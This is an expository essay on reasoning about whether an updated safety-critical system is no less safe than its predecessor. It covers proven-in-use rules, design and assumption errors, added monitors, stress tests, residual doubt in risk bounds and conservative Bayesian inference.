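# Design errors and false assumptions in arguments that a system update is safer

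## Safety cases and the problem of a changed system

Engineers who build safety-critical systems, from reactor protection to self-driving cars, usually replace or modify something that already works. They often argue that the new version is at least as safe as the old one, and that the old version's years without an accident therefore count as evidence for the new one. Developers of AI models reason the same way when they replace one model with another. The argument is attractive because evidence about a new system is scarcest when someone has to decide whether to use it. It can fail if the change contains a design error, which gives the new version a way to fail that the old one lacked, or if the analysis contains an assumption error, which is a false statement about the system, its users or its surroundings.

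### The parts of a safety case

In many industries, such arguments go into a safety case, a documented argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given environment. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins report in *Safety Cases* that the practice began in the nuclear industry in the 1950s, and that new defence, nuclear and rail systems in Britain now need a safety case before the authorities approve them. They also found very little research on whether safety cases improve safety, but say the same is true of most safety work because the effect is so hard to measure.

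*The SHIP Safety Case Approach* (Bishop and Bloomfield, 1995) describes a safety case as made up of claims, evidence, arguments and assumptions. A claim is a statement about a property of the system. Evidence is what supports the claim, such as test results or field records. An argument links the evidence to the claim by a rule of inference, which may be a logical proof, a statistical calculation or a judgement against a standard. An assumption is a statement that the argument needs but that may not always hold in the real world.

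A safety case for a nuclear reactor's emergency shutdown system might claim that, when the temperature passes a set limit, the system fails to shut the reactor down no more than once in 10,000 occasions. The evidence is 30,000 simulated emergencies, in all of which the system acted correctly. The statistical argument is that a system that failed more often than once in 10,000 would very probably have failed at least once in so many trials. The assumption is that the simulated emergencies resemble the ones the plant will produce, both in kind and in proportion. If the simulator never combines a slow leak with a stuck valve, the claim may be false even though the system acted correctly in all 30,000 simulations.

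Engineers can estimate how likely some assumptions are to hold. Bishop and Bloomfield imagine a plant that is safe provided that at least two feed pumps are always available. Engineers can separately calculate the chance that fewer than two pumps are available, then qualify the safety claim by stating, for example, a 0.999 chance of safe operation in any one year. The assumption about the simulator is much harder to quantify.

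### Demands, and two kinds of uncertainty

A demand is an occasion on which the system must act. The probability of failure on demand (pfd) is the chance that the system fails on a demand chosen at random from those its environment produces. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, recommend this measure for equipment that acts only when something else goes wrong, such as a reactor shutdown system. A rate of failures per hour is a better measure for equipment in continuous control of a dangerous process. Either measure can suit a vehicle. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2021), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, allow either a single trip or a single mile to count as a demand.

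The usual model treats demands as a Bernoulli process, like repeated tosses of a biased coin. Each demand has the same probability of failure, and the result of one does not affect the next. Suppose the pfd is exactly one in 1,000 and the system meets 1,000 demands. The chance of no failures is about 37%, the chance of exactly one is also about 37%, and the chance of two or more is about 26%. Knowing the pfd exactly would not remove this chance variation in outcomes.

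A given system in a given use has one definite probability of failure on demand (pfd), but in practice nobody knows what it is. Bishop and colleagues call this uncertainty "epistemic", meaning that it lies in the assessor's knowledge and not in the machine. In one of their examples, the early Space Shuttle software had a 1-in-67 chance per flight of failing to start, and that chance was present from the beginning, however confident its developers were.

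An assessor can express doubt about the pfd by assigning probabilities to its possible values, then use Bayesian inference to revise them as results come in. Suppose the assessor is 90% sure that the pfd is one in 10,000 and gives a 10% chance that it is one in 100. The system then handles 1,000 demands without failing. A system with the lower pfd would do this about nine times in ten, and one with the higher pfd about once in 23,000 attempts. The probability the assessor assigns to the higher pfd therefore falls from 10% to roughly one in 190,000. Testing has reduced the uncertainty about the pfd but has not changed the chance variation.

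### Why testing runs out

The example works well because a failure rate of one in 100 is easy to detect. Society demands far lower rates where people may die, and those are much harder to verify by testing.

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the RAND Corporation, asked how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show that they kill no more people per mile than human drivers do. Let F be the chance of a fatal failure in one mile and R = 1 − F the chance of getting through that mile without one. If all miles are alike and independent, the chance of n miles without a death is R multiplied by itself n times, or Rⁿ. Now suppose the cars are exactly as dangerous as human drivers. If Rⁿ is only 5%, a clean record over n miles would be a surprise for such cars, and a greater surprise for worse ones. Anyone who sees a clean record of that length can therefore claim, with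 95% confidence, that the cars are no worse than the benchmark. In general the confidence C is 1 − Rⁿ, which rearranges to

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R).

American drivers caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so F is 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ and ln(R) is very nearly −1.09 × 10⁻⁸. For C = 95%, the numerator is ln(0.05), about −3.0, and dividing it by ln(R) gives 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

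For 95% confidence, the formula puts the number of clean trials needed at about three divided by the failure rate to be shown. (The 30,000 simulated emergencies above came from the same rule.) The rarer the harm, the more trials are needed. Human drivers cause 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so showing that rate would take just under four million miles without an injury. The 275 million miles needed for deaths is the best case, since it assumes that none occur. If the cars killed people at the human rate and the testers wanted to measure that rate to within 20%, they would have to wait for 96 deaths, which would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet.

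Littlewood and Strigini had earlier reached the same limit using Bayesian reasoning. Their main example was the requirement that critical systems in civil airliners suffer fewer than one catastrophic failure in 10⁹ hours of operation. This requirement is reasonable for a large fleet, since it still leaves about a one-in-ten chance of at least one such failure among 1,000 aircraft over a 30-year life. They showed that an observer who starts with no opinion, and then watches a system run for some time without failure, should give even odds that it will run for the same time again without failure. Such an observer would have to watch the system run without failure for 10⁹ hours, or about 114,000 years, before giving even odds that it will run for another 10⁹ hours.

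The alternative is to start with an opinion about the system's reliability, but the conclusion then rests almost entirely on that opinion. In another of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, the target is a median time to failure of a million hours and the test lasts a thousand, so the assessor must in effect believe in the million hours before the test begins. They looked for other sources of such a belief, including the developers' past successes and mathematical proofs about the program, and judged that each could support only modest claims. They concluded that no means existed to validate very high reliability in systems that depend on complex software. Engineers might well achieve it, but they would not know that they had until the product had run reliably for a very long time. One practical answer is to avoid needing such high reliability from the software. Under guidelines for the British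 nuclear industry at the time, assessors were never to assume a probability of failure on demand lower than one in 10,000 for safety-critical software, which left independent safety equipment to provide the remaining protection.

Later work has qualified the RAND conclusion without overturning it. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) objected that calculations like RAND's ignore everything known about a car before it reaches the road, even though its builders always take precautions that justify some confidence in advance. Zhao, Salako and colleagues thought that combining test results with other kinds of verification might support stronger claims about self-driving cars, but said that how to combine them soundly was an open question. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list of safety engineers, still judged the RAND conclusion right and strong claims hard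 to prove. He also pointed to its weakest premise, that neither the car nor the way people use it changes, and agreed that this is normally wrong.

### What a change does to the record

The formula Rⁿ assumes that R is the same for every mile. If the developers update the car halfway through, the first half of the miles has one value of R and the second half has another. A first half without failures is then evidence only about the old value, unless there is a reason to think the two are connected. Taken strictly, this means the count of test miles must restart after every update. Self-driving cars change often, and Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022) write in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation* that repeating substantial road testing for each version "seems unaffordable".

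A small change to software can make a large difference to its reliability, whereas a small change to a steel beam often makes only a small difference. Littlewood and Strigini explain that software fails because of particular, non-obvious combinations of events, not because of too much of some stress that an engineer could measure and limit. They therefore warn that the possible loss of reliability from a bad fix is "unbounded". Bishop and Bloomfield point out that a different mix of inputs can radically alter the failure rate of even an unchanged program, because a fault does harm only when inputs trigger it.

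The best-known safety-standard rule for this situation is in IEC 61508, the international standard for electrical, electronic and programmable electronic safety systems. The 61508 Association's *Proven-in-Use Policy* (2023) explains that plant operators may fit a familiar instrument that nobody has assessed under the standard only if it is "proven in use". *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety* (Salako, Strigini and Zhao, 2021) gives the strict form of this condition, which is that the past experience must concern an identical system under identical conditions of use, so good behaviour by a slightly different version does not count.

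The published wording is less strict than that, at least about conditions. Guidance from 2005, which appears in Omron's *Can An E/E/PE Safety-Related System Contain Hardware ...*, requires the earlier conditions to be "the same as, or sufficiently close to" the new ones. If they differ at all, the applicant must show by analysis and testing that hidden faults are unlikely enough. Ladkin (2013), in *Assessing Critical SW as “Proven in Use”*, found that the software part of the 2010 edition requires only "sufficiently similar" use, which he thought much too lax.

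He made the point with an invented but realistic case. A supplier sells a temperature sensor whose software has run for more than half a million hours in 100 installations without a dangerous failure. By the zero-failure formula, that supports a rate of at most one failure in 100,000 hours with better than 99% confidence. Then the maker of some auxiliary chips discontinues them. The supplier fits the successor model, with thorough evidence that it carries out the old instructions exactly as before, and sells the sensor to a new plant. In the earlier plants, extreme heat and caustic air were signs of a fault, so the operators shut down and restarted. In the new plant, these conditions occur for a few hours every day and are within the sensor's specification. But the new chips report errors more often in them, sometimes four at once, and no restart clears the memory set aside for logging errors.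 The third burst of four overflows that memory, and the software stops. The sensor now fails dangerously about every two weeks, roughly 300 times the permitted rate. The calculation was correct, but the half-million hours of operation were with different chips in milder conditions.

Salako and colleagues raise the opposite objection, suggesting that it is "too Draconian" to discard the old record altogether after a change. They accept that the record is no longer a sample of the process one wants to predict. But small changes rarely ruin reliability, although they can, so the old record remains relevant, only somewhat less so. Discarding it does the most harm when the required failure rate is very low, because the assessor never has enough evidence in such cases and needs all of it. They concede that it is hard to say how much less relevant the record has become.

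Ladkin's case does not refute them, since they do not propose to accept the half-million hours at face value. It does show that any discount for the remaining doubt has to cover mistakes the assessor has not noticed. The supplier's evidence about the chips was excellent, and the trouble came from a difference in use that the assessor had considered and thought harmless.

### Improvement claims

A claim that the change did no harm usually supplies the missing link between the old system's record and the new system. Call the old version A and the new version B, and write X_A and X_B for their probabilities of failure on demand (pfds). The improvement claim is that B is no less safe than A, or X_B ≤ X_A, so despite the name, B need not be any better. A and B can also stand for the same system in its old and new environments, so a "proven in use" argument is an improvement claim too. If the claim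 is true, counting A's clean record as B's errs only "in the direction of pessimism", as Bishop and colleagues put it.

Several industries already use claims of this kind under different names, which *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) brings together. French railway safety law requires a changed system to be "globally at least equivalent" (GALE) to the previous one. In the United States, the maker of a new medical device can obtain simplified approval from the Food and Drug Administration by showing that the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. Littlewood and colleagues use the term "not worse than the existing system" (NWTES). They were surprised that apparently nobody had defined any of the three notions mathematically or worked out what it allows an assessor to conclude.

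"No worse" can be hard to define, even in words. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of an alarm that warns a human operator of danger. Its effect on safety depends on how often it misses real emergencies, how often it gives false alarms, its display, and the operators' training. A new model that misses fewer emergencies but gives more false alarms may or may not make the plant safer, depending on what the operators do when it sounds.

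## What it means to claim that an update is no less safe

Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues write about changes that developers can prove to be improvements, "bar major errors in design or analysis assumptions". Most of the difficulty lies in that qualification. Laid out in full, the argument for an update has four premises:

1. A has been safe enough.
2. The change does what its designers meant it to do and adds no new way to fail.
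3. The analysis that shows this is correct, and its assumptions are true.
4. B will work in conditions no harsher than A's.

The conclusion is that B is no less safe than A, with confidence φ, where φ is the probability that the improvement claim is true given the evidence.

Premises 2 to 4 support the claim that the update is no less safe than its predecessor. Premise 1 makes that comparison useful, because an update to a dangerous system can be no less safe than its predecessor and still be dangerous.

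Premises 2 and 4 concern the machine and its surroundings, whereas premise 3 concerns the reasoning in the analysis. If premises 2 and 4 are true, B is no less safe than A even if the analysis was worthless. But an assessor usually has only the analysis to go on, so any doubt about it is also a reason to doubt the claim. At worst the doubts add up, so an assessor who sees a 3% chance that premise 2 is false, 2% for premise 3 and 1% for premise 4 can put φ at 94% or more. It may be more because B can be no less safe than A even when a premise is false. For example, B may fail in one new way but avoid ten old ones. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, found that A's failure-free miles would count as B's own if φ were exactly 1, but they count for less if φ is any lower.

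### Design errors and assumption errors

A design error lies in the change itself, and the theory of program correctness gives a precise test for whether a change has given B a new way to fail. *Program Repair by Stepwise Correctness Enhancement* (Diallo, Ghardallou and Mili, 2016) uses the term "competence domain" for the set of inputs on which a program does what its specification requires. One program is "more correct" than another if its competence domain contains all of the other's. The two domains may be equal, so "more correct" allows a tie, just as "improvement" does here. The programs need not behave alike, since a specification may permit several right answers. B has a new way to fail if some input is in A's competence domain but not in B's. Such an input is a regression, which means that the old version handled it correctly and the new version gets it wrong.

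An assumption error is reliance on a false assumption in the safety analysis. It can occur even when neither machine has a fault, so finding one requires checking the statements in the safety case against the world, whereas a design error is found by comparing B with A. Premise 4 describes the surroundings, so relying on it when it is false is also an assumption error.

The boundary between a design error and a false assumption is harder to see when a monitor shares a sensor with the system it watches. Suppose system A shuts down a reactor when a temperature sensor passes a limit. Its update, B, adds a monitor that can also order a shutdown but reads the same sensor. The analysts assume that the two channels fail independently, but if the sensor sticks at a low reading, neither channel will detect an emergency. A would have failed in the same case, and B adds no new way to fail. The false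 assumption is therefore not a design error, and it invalidates any claim that B is a hundred times safer than A without undermining the claim that B is an improvement.

Now suppose that wiring the monitor to the sensor lowers the signal by a few degrees, so that the original channel acts too late in a fast emergency. This is a design error, because A would have handled that emergency and B does not. There is also an assumption error, because the analysts relied on the original channel working as before. Running B on emergencies that A handled can catch the design error, and measuring the signal with the monitor attached can catch the assumption error.

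In a third variant, the wiring is harmless, but the maintenance staff trust the new monitor and inspect the sensor half as often. The sensor now sticks more often, and B misses more emergencies than A did. The change itself contained no mistake, but the argument for it falsely assumed that people would look after the sensor as before. This assumption error is enough to defeat the improvement claim.

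Littlewood and colleagues describe another case that falls under both headings. Engineers replace a component with one that meets its written specification more reliably, but the specification misdescribes what the system needs from the component, so the new part makes the system worse. A mistake in calculation is a different kind of error because it cannot itself make B more dangerous, though it can hide an error that does.

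### A better process and fewer defects

In *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*, Salako and colleagues set out six possible grounds for claiming an improvement. They warn that carelessly translating such evidence into a mathematical claim can invalidate the conclusion, even if the later steps are sound.

One ground for claiming that an update is no less safe is that it came from a better development process. B is a plug-in replacement for A and meets the same specification, but was developed with less error-prone methods, better verification and better staff. All of this evidence is about the two processes rather than A or B in particular, so the claim is false if B is an unusually poor product of the better process, or if A was an unusually good product of the worse one.

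Another reason to believe that B is no less safe than A is that B is A with known defects removed. The developers have replaced a failure-prone part or corrected a design fault, so some of A's failures will not happen in B. But B is less safe if the repair introduces a new fault that outweighs the old one. Salako and colleagues would therefore limit φ to what the record of similar repairs supports, meaning repairs to systems of similar complexity under a similar procedure for approving changes. Littlewood and colleagues suggest one half as a conservative lower bound for φ, because programmers who try to fix a fault succeed more often than they make things worse.

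A small program from Diallo and colleagues shows how repairs that are each correct can cause an error when combined. The program should add up items 1 to N in a list, but it adds up items 0 to N − 1. One programmer could change the counter to run from 1 to N. Another could keep the counter as it is and make the program read the item after the one the counter points to. Either repair works alone, but with both, the program adds up items 2 to N + 1.

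Diallo and colleagues recommend testing a repair on inputs that the old version handled correctly, since those are the ones on which it could do harm. Testers usually check whether the new version is right on every input, but even a successful repair may fail that test if other faults remain. A test for improvement must not count the new version's failures on inputs where the old version also failed, so the new version may pass most of the test simply because the old one was bad.

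### An added protection channel

The third ground is the strongest in logic. B consists of A and an independent safety monitor that can take the safety action by itself. Let U_A be the set of demands on which A fails unsafely, U_B the corresponding set for B, and P(D) the probability that a demand is D. B fails only if the original system and the monitor both fail. Every demand in U_B is therefore also in U_A, which gives

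X_B = Σ P(D) over U_B ≤ Σ P(D) over U_A = X_A.

The sum on the right contains every term of the sum on the left and perhaps some others, and no probability is negative, so the right-hand sum is at least as large. We can conclude this without knowing which demands are in either set or how likely any of them is. *Programming Without Refinement* (Benabdelali, Labed Jilani and colleagues, 2018) likewise concludes that a more correct program is at least as reliable under any distribution of inputs.

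If B's failures are not a subset of A's, B is no longer guaranteed to be at least as safe as A under every mix of demands. Suppose A fails only on slow leaks and B only on power cuts. Then B is safer in a plant where leaks are more common than power cuts, and A is safer where power cuts are more common. Anyone claiming that B is no worse has to specify the mix of demands, because the claim may be false for a different mix.

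The same notation shows what premises 2 and 4 contribute. Let P_A(U) be the probability that a demand falls in the set U under A's conditions, and P_B(U) the probability under B's. Then

X_B − X_A = [P_B(U_B) − P_B(U_A)] + [P_B(U_A) − P_A(U_A)].

The first bracket compares the two systems under the new conditions. It can be positive only if B fails on some demand that A would have handled, and premise 2 rules that out. The second bracket compares the old and new conditions for the old system. It is positive only if the demands on which A fails are more common than before, which is what "harsher" must mean in premise 4. If both premises hold, neither bracket is positive and X_B ≤ X_A. Because the first bracket uses the new conditions, a regression that hardly mattered under the old conditions can matter a great deal under the new ones. In Ladkin's sensor example, the fault that the new chips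 caused would have done no harm in the earlier plants.

An added channel can still make a system worse. The monitor may interfere with the original, as in the wiring example, or it may take the safety action when it should not. An unnecessary shutdown is usually only a nuisance in a reactor, but sudden braking on a motorway is dangerous. For a car, such false alarms are new failures that belong in U_B. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues regard errors that make an extra channel harmful as "quite rare", and Salako and colleagues would base the degree of doubt on how often such errors have occurred. The subset argument also requires the original part of B to work exactly as it did in A, which retraining a learned model does not ensure.

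### Two kinds of stress test

In the next two grounds, the system stays the same. A is a test environment that engineers have deliberately made hard, and B is ordinary use. The claim is that a system that passes the test in A will do at least as well in B.

Sort the demands into types. Let q_i be the probability that the system fails on a demand of type i, and let a_i and b_i be the shares of that type in the test and in use. The two probabilities of failure on demand are then

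X_A = Σ a_i q_i and X_B = Σ b_i q_i.

Salako and colleagues require the test to generate demands within each type exactly as they arise in use, so that q_i is the same in both sums. They also require the test to contain a larger share of the types on which the system fails more often.

This is enough because there is then a value q such that every type with a larger share in the test than in use fails with probability at least q, and every type with a smaller share fails with probability at most q. For each type, the product (a_i − b_i)(q_i − q) is zero or positive, because its two factors never have opposite signs. When these products are added over all types, the terms in q cancel, since the shares add up to 1 both in the test and in use, leaving X_A − X_B. The pfd in the test is therefore no lower than in use.

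The grounds differ in how the engineers know which types are hard. In the fourth, they know from the limits of the system's hardware, such as a part that works less reliably when hot. The claim is false if they have misidentified the hard types. It can also be false if a bug in the test-generating software makes, for example, the hot demands easier than real ones, since q_i then differs between test and use.

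The fifth ground concerns software faults, which engineers cannot predict from physical limits. Instead, they exaggerate the types of demand on which earlier systems tended to fail. That experience describes averages over many systems, so each q_i in the derivation becomes an expected value, and the derivation shows only that the expected value of X_B is no higher than that of X_A. Even when that is true, it can be misleading about the particular system being assessed.

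Suppose hot demands make up 10% of use, but engineers raise them to 40% of the test because earlier systems failed more often on them, on one in 1,000 compared with one in 10,000 of all other demands. To keep the test the same size, the engineers cut cold starts from 5% to 1% and ordinary demands from 85% to 59%. If the new system fails at the same rates as the earlier ones, it fails 460 times per million demands in the test and 190 times in use, so the test is more than twice as hard as use. But if a software fault makes the new system fail on one cold start in 100, it fails about 559 times per million demands in the test and 685 times in use. The test is then easier than use, because cold starts are five times as common in use.

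### A milder environment

The last ground applies when a product stays the same and moves to an easier setting. Salako and colleagues give the example of an off-the-shelf industrial controller developed for non-critical work, with little formal evidence of dependability. It has proved very reliable in one environment and has no bad reputation elsewhere. The new environment contains fewer of the inputs that usually trouble products of this kind. The claim is false if this controller has trouble with other inputs instead, and it may then be much less reliable than before.

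Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, work through a similar case in which an autonomous vehicle stays in the same city as winter turns to summer. They describe each season by how often each driving scenario occurs, because the same scenarios can arise in both. In their example, adverse scenarios such as rain or poor visibility make up 14% of winter driving and 9% of summer driving. They take this to support 90% confidence that the car is no less safe in summer.

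That confidence depends on the car failing less often in ordinary scenarios than in adverse ones. In the stress-test formula with only these two types of scenario, moving from winter to summer turns 5% of all scenarios from adverse to ordinary, so the pfd falls by 0.05 times the amount by which the failure probability in adverse scenarios exceeds that in ordinary ones. If this car fails more often in ordinary scenarios, the pfd rises instead. The calculation also assumes that each type of scenario is as difficult in summer as in winter. Glare also varies with the season, and a car that copes with rain but not with glare may not fit the analysts' idea of "adverse".

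The two percentages show that one kind of exposure falls, but the 90% figure does not follow from them. It is a judgement, and there is little practice to guide it. In 2020 Littlewood and colleagues knew of no real case in which anyone had put a number on such a belief. The 2026 work applies only to a car that does not change, and defers software updates to later work.

### Claims about a class and claims about a pair

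Some of these grounds support a claim about a class of systems, such as "systems built this way are usually better than systems built that way", while others support a claim about this pair of versions. An assessor may write down φ = 0.9 in either case, so a reader can't tell from the number which kind of claim the grounds support.

A better development process supports a class claim. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues imagine randomly and independently picking one system developed with the older methods and one developed with the newer methods. φ is the proportion of such picks in which the newer system is no less safe. The case of the off-the-shelf controller is similar, because the evidence about stressful inputs comes from its product category, and software stress tests rely on averages over earlier systems.

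As an example of a claim about a pair, Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues describe a design, B, that engineers changed to fix particular weaknesses of A. A fault tree, which traces how combinations of smaller failures could produce a dangerous one, shows that B is safer than A. The assumptions or calculations could still be wrong, so the assessor sets φ by asking how often changes that passed such an analysis have turned out to do harm. Removing defects, adding a channel and stress-testing hardware also support claims of this kind.

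For the class claim, the assessor uses history to learn how good systems of each type tend to be, and for the pair claim, to learn how often an argument connecting one version to the next has proved wrong.

### Unconditional improvement

The difference matters once A has built up a good record. If A proves to be excellent, does the assessor still believe that B is at least as good? Unconditional improvement is the condition that B is no less safe than A with probability φ, whatever A's true pfd. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues define it by requiring, for every interval I between 0 and 1,

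(1 − φ) · P(X_B ≤ X_A and X_A in I) = φ · P(X_B > X_A and X_A in I).

Adding φ · P(X_B ≤ X_A and X_A in I) to both sides gives a more readable form:

P(X_B ≤ X_A and X_A in I) = φ · P(X_A in I).

In other words, if the assessor learned that A's pfd lay in some narrow range, such as between one in 100,000 and one in 10,000, their confidence that B was no worse than A would still be φ. The same is true for any other possible range.

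A class claim does not normally meet this condition. Suppose that 80% of systems built the old way have a pfd of one in 1,000 and the other 20% have a pfd of one in 100,000. Of systems built the new way, half have a pfd of one in 10,000 and half one in 100,000. Suppose we pick an old system, A, and a new system, B, at random. If A's pfd is one in 1,000, B is always better. If A's pfd is one in 100,000, B matches it half the time. B is therefore no worse than A in 80% + 10% = 90% of picks, so φ is 0.9.

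Now A handles 10,000 demands without a failure. A poor specimen would do this about once in 22,000 attempts and a good one about nine times in ten, so A is almost certainly good. B has only an even chance of being no worse than a good A, so φ has fallen from 90% to 50%. The assessor has learned nothing about B from A's record, because the two picks were independent. In general, if A's pfd is x, the chance that an independently chosen B is no worse is the chance that B's pfd is at most x, which usually shrinks as x does.

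A is again one of the same two kinds, but B is now A with an added monitor. Suppose that, whether A is good or poor, one in ten such additions contains a design error that makes the system worse. Then φ is 90% for both kinds of A and stays at 90% after the 10,000 demands. This time the record does help, because B's reliability depends on A's. The assessor can be about 90% confident that B's pfd is one in 100,000 or lower.

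*Proofs of Conservative Confidence Bounds on PFD, Using Claims of Improved Reliability* (Salako, Strigini and Zhao, 2021) proves in general that, under this condition, the probability that B is worse than A stays at 1 − φ after any number of failure-free demands on A. Failure-free demands make low values of A's pfd more credible and high values less so, but the probability that B is worse is 1 − φ at every value, so its average does not change. A's record is therefore evidence about A's pfd, but not about whether the change did harm.

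A claim about a pair can also fail to meet the condition. If A fails often, a repair may remove many failures and add a few, leaving B better overall. If A hardly ever fails, the repair has little to remove, and the same few new failures make B worse. The chance that B is no worse then depends on A's pfd. An assessor can avoid this by taking φ to be the probability that the change added no new failure. This is usually lower than the probability that B is no worse overall, but it is the one premise 2 requires. The assessor still has to argue that it would be no lower if A turned out to be very reliable.

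## How much doubt is left, and what it does to the estimate of risk

An assessor who is 99% confident in an improvement claim has a residual doubt of 1%, which is a hundred times larger than the failure probability of a system that fails once in 10,000 demands. How much the doubt matters depends on how badly B would perform if the claim were false, and assessors usually have little evidence about that.

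### The chance that B fails on its next demand

Littlewood and colleagues worked out the simplest case, in which the assessor knows that A's pfd is exactly p_A. They put a limit on B's expected pfd, which is the average of its possible values, each weighted by its probability. This is also the probability, for someone who knows what the assessor knows, that B fails on its next demand. If the improvement claim is true, B's pfd is at most p_A. If it is false, B's pfd could be anything up to 1. Weighting the two cases by φ and 1 − φ gives

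E[X_B] ≤ φ · p_A + (1 − φ).

With p_A = 0.0001 and φ = 0.99, the first term is 0.000099 and the second is 0.01, so the bound is about 0.0101. A fails once in 10,000 demands, but the assessor can claim only that B's chance of failing on its next demand is at most about one in 99. Almost all of the bound comes from the second term, which is the doubt. Making A ten times safer would lower the bound by less than 1%, while halving the doubt would nearly halve it.

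A system that fails on every demand is an extreme possibility, and an assessor may be able to rule it out. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, give a version of the bound that allows for this. Let q_L be the pfd that a safety case claims to have shown, p_L the probability that the claim is true, and q_H the worst pfd the system could have if it is false. The expected pfd is then at most

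p_L · q_L + (1 − p_L) · q_H.

In one example, a safety case is meant to give 99% confidence that the probability of failure on demand is no worse than one in a billion, and the assessor is sure that it is no worse than one in 1,000. The upper bound on the probability of failure is then about one in 100,000, which is 10,000 times the claimed figure.

Without a credible q_H, the result is much worse. *New systems, inevitable doubt, actual risk* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2023) concludes that if there is 90% confidence that a system's pfd is one in a million, its real risk per mission at the start of operation is between almost zero and about one in ten.

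Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, uses invented figures for airliners to explain why an assessor's doubt can be treated as a risk to passengers. Suppose that 90% of newly certified models crash at most once in ten million flights, but the other 10% crash once in 100. A passenger who boards a new model and knows nothing else about it faces a crash risk of up to about one in 1,000.

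Bishop and colleagues suggest several reasons why safety cases seldom include this calculation. Treating a verified claim as true is simpler, and companies and politicians have reasons to prefer that. Many people also accept that "safe" means a low probability of accidents but are uneasy about being uncertain of that probability. Regulators nevertheless act as though claims may be wrong, since they require close monitoring of systems in operation.

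### Sound and flawed arguments

The same reasoning applies to any calculation of a very small risk. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, discuss a report that puts the probability of some catastrophe at one in a billion. That figure is the probability of catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. The full probability is

P(harm) = P(harm | sound) · P(sound) + P(harm | flawed) · P(flawed).

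Suppose the argument looks solid, with only a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw, and that even if it is flawed, the chance of catastrophe is only 1 in 1,000. The possibility of a flaw then adds one in a million to the risk, which makes the total about a thousand times the reported figure. If the catastrophe did happen, the most likely explanation would be that the argument was flawed.

When a reported risk is close to zero, allowing for possible error in the argument nearly always raises the estimate, because almost any other figure is higher. Ord and colleagues agree that, in general, extra uncertainty could just as well lower an estimate as raise it. They also argue that the situation isn't hopeless, even if no argument is ever certain to be sound. A second, independent argument for the same conclusion reduces the chance that both are flawed, and the remaining doubt may be small enough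 for the stakes.

They divide the ways an argument can fail into an inadequate theory, an inadequate model and a wrong calculation. In the earlier example of a reactor monitor that shares a temperature sensor with the system it watches, probability theory is adequate and the arithmetic may be perfect, but the model wrongly treats the two channels as independent. If errors in calculation are unrelated to the other two kinds, the probability that the argument is sound is

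P(theory adequate) · P(model adequate | theory adequate) · P(calculation correct).

Ord and colleagues used published error rates to get rough values. One statistical analysis estimated that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 papers if every journal were scrutinized as closely as the leading ones. Hospital staff get about 1% to 2% of drug doses wrong, although lives depend on them. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding and copying. None of these figures comes from safety cases, which independent reviewers often check, so they suggest only that a doubt of one in 1,000 would be optimistic for a long argument. The record of past changes is a more direct guide to φ.

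A flawed argument can still have a true conclusion, so the chance of a flaw can be higher than 1 − φ, the chance that the update is not safer. If 5% of arguments for an update are flawed, but half of those updates are safer anyway, φ is 97.5% and 1 − φ is only 2.5%.

An assessor can also make a weaker claim to gain confidence in it. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) compares the claim that an AI system poses no cyber-risk at all with the claim that harm above a stated size has at most a stated probability. The second claim is weaker, but the argument for it may deserve more confidence. With q_H = 1 in the bound above, 90% confidence that the pfd is at most one in a million limits the expected pfd to about 0.1, while 99.9% confidence that it is at most one in 1,000 limits the expected pfd to about 0.002. A safety case can contain both claims, with the argument for the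 weaker one as a backup.

### How B's own operation reduces the doubt

As B operates without accidents, the worst case becomes less bad. Bishop and colleagues assume 80% confidence that a system's probability of failure on demand is no higher than one in 100,000, with no other limit on how high it might be. Before the first demand, the worst case is that the system always fails if this claim is false, so the upper bound on the probability of failure is about 20%. They found that about 1,000 accident-free demands bring the bound down to one in 10,000.

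The pfd that adds most to the risk gets smaller as successes accumulate. After 1,000 successes, a pfd of one in ten is no longer believable, because such a system would almost certainly have failed by then. A pfd of one in a million is believable but adds hardly any risk. After n successes, a possible pfd x contributes risk in proportion to x(1 − x)ⁿ, which is largest when x is 1/(n + 1), so the worst case is a pfd of roughly one in n. After 10,000 successes, the bound is just under two in 100,000. With more successes, it approaches the claimed one in 100,000 but never quite reaches it. Proving a lower q_L with the same confidence would help only in the long run, since early on nearly all the risk comes from the chance that the claim is false.

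These successes have to be B's own. Whether A's successes can replace them depends on how the assessor believes the two systems are related, and small differences in that belief have large effects.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

Ordinary Bayesian inference requires a prior distribution, which gives a probability to every possible range of the pfd before any results come in. Assessors rarely have evidence for so much detail. Littlewood and colleagues contrast two beliefs: that the pfd follows a beta distribution (a standard family of curves) with parameters 1 and 1,000, and that there is at least an 80% chance the pfd is below one in 1,000. The second would be far easier for an assessor to defend to a regulator.

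Conservative Bayesian inference uses only beliefs of the second kind. The assessor first chooses a claim to assess, such as "the pfd is at most p_r", and a formula for the probability of the observed results given each possible pfd. The assessor then states the few prior beliefs that the evidence supports. Many prior distributions are consistent with those beliefs. The method updates all of them on the results and takes the lowest resulting confidence in the claim.

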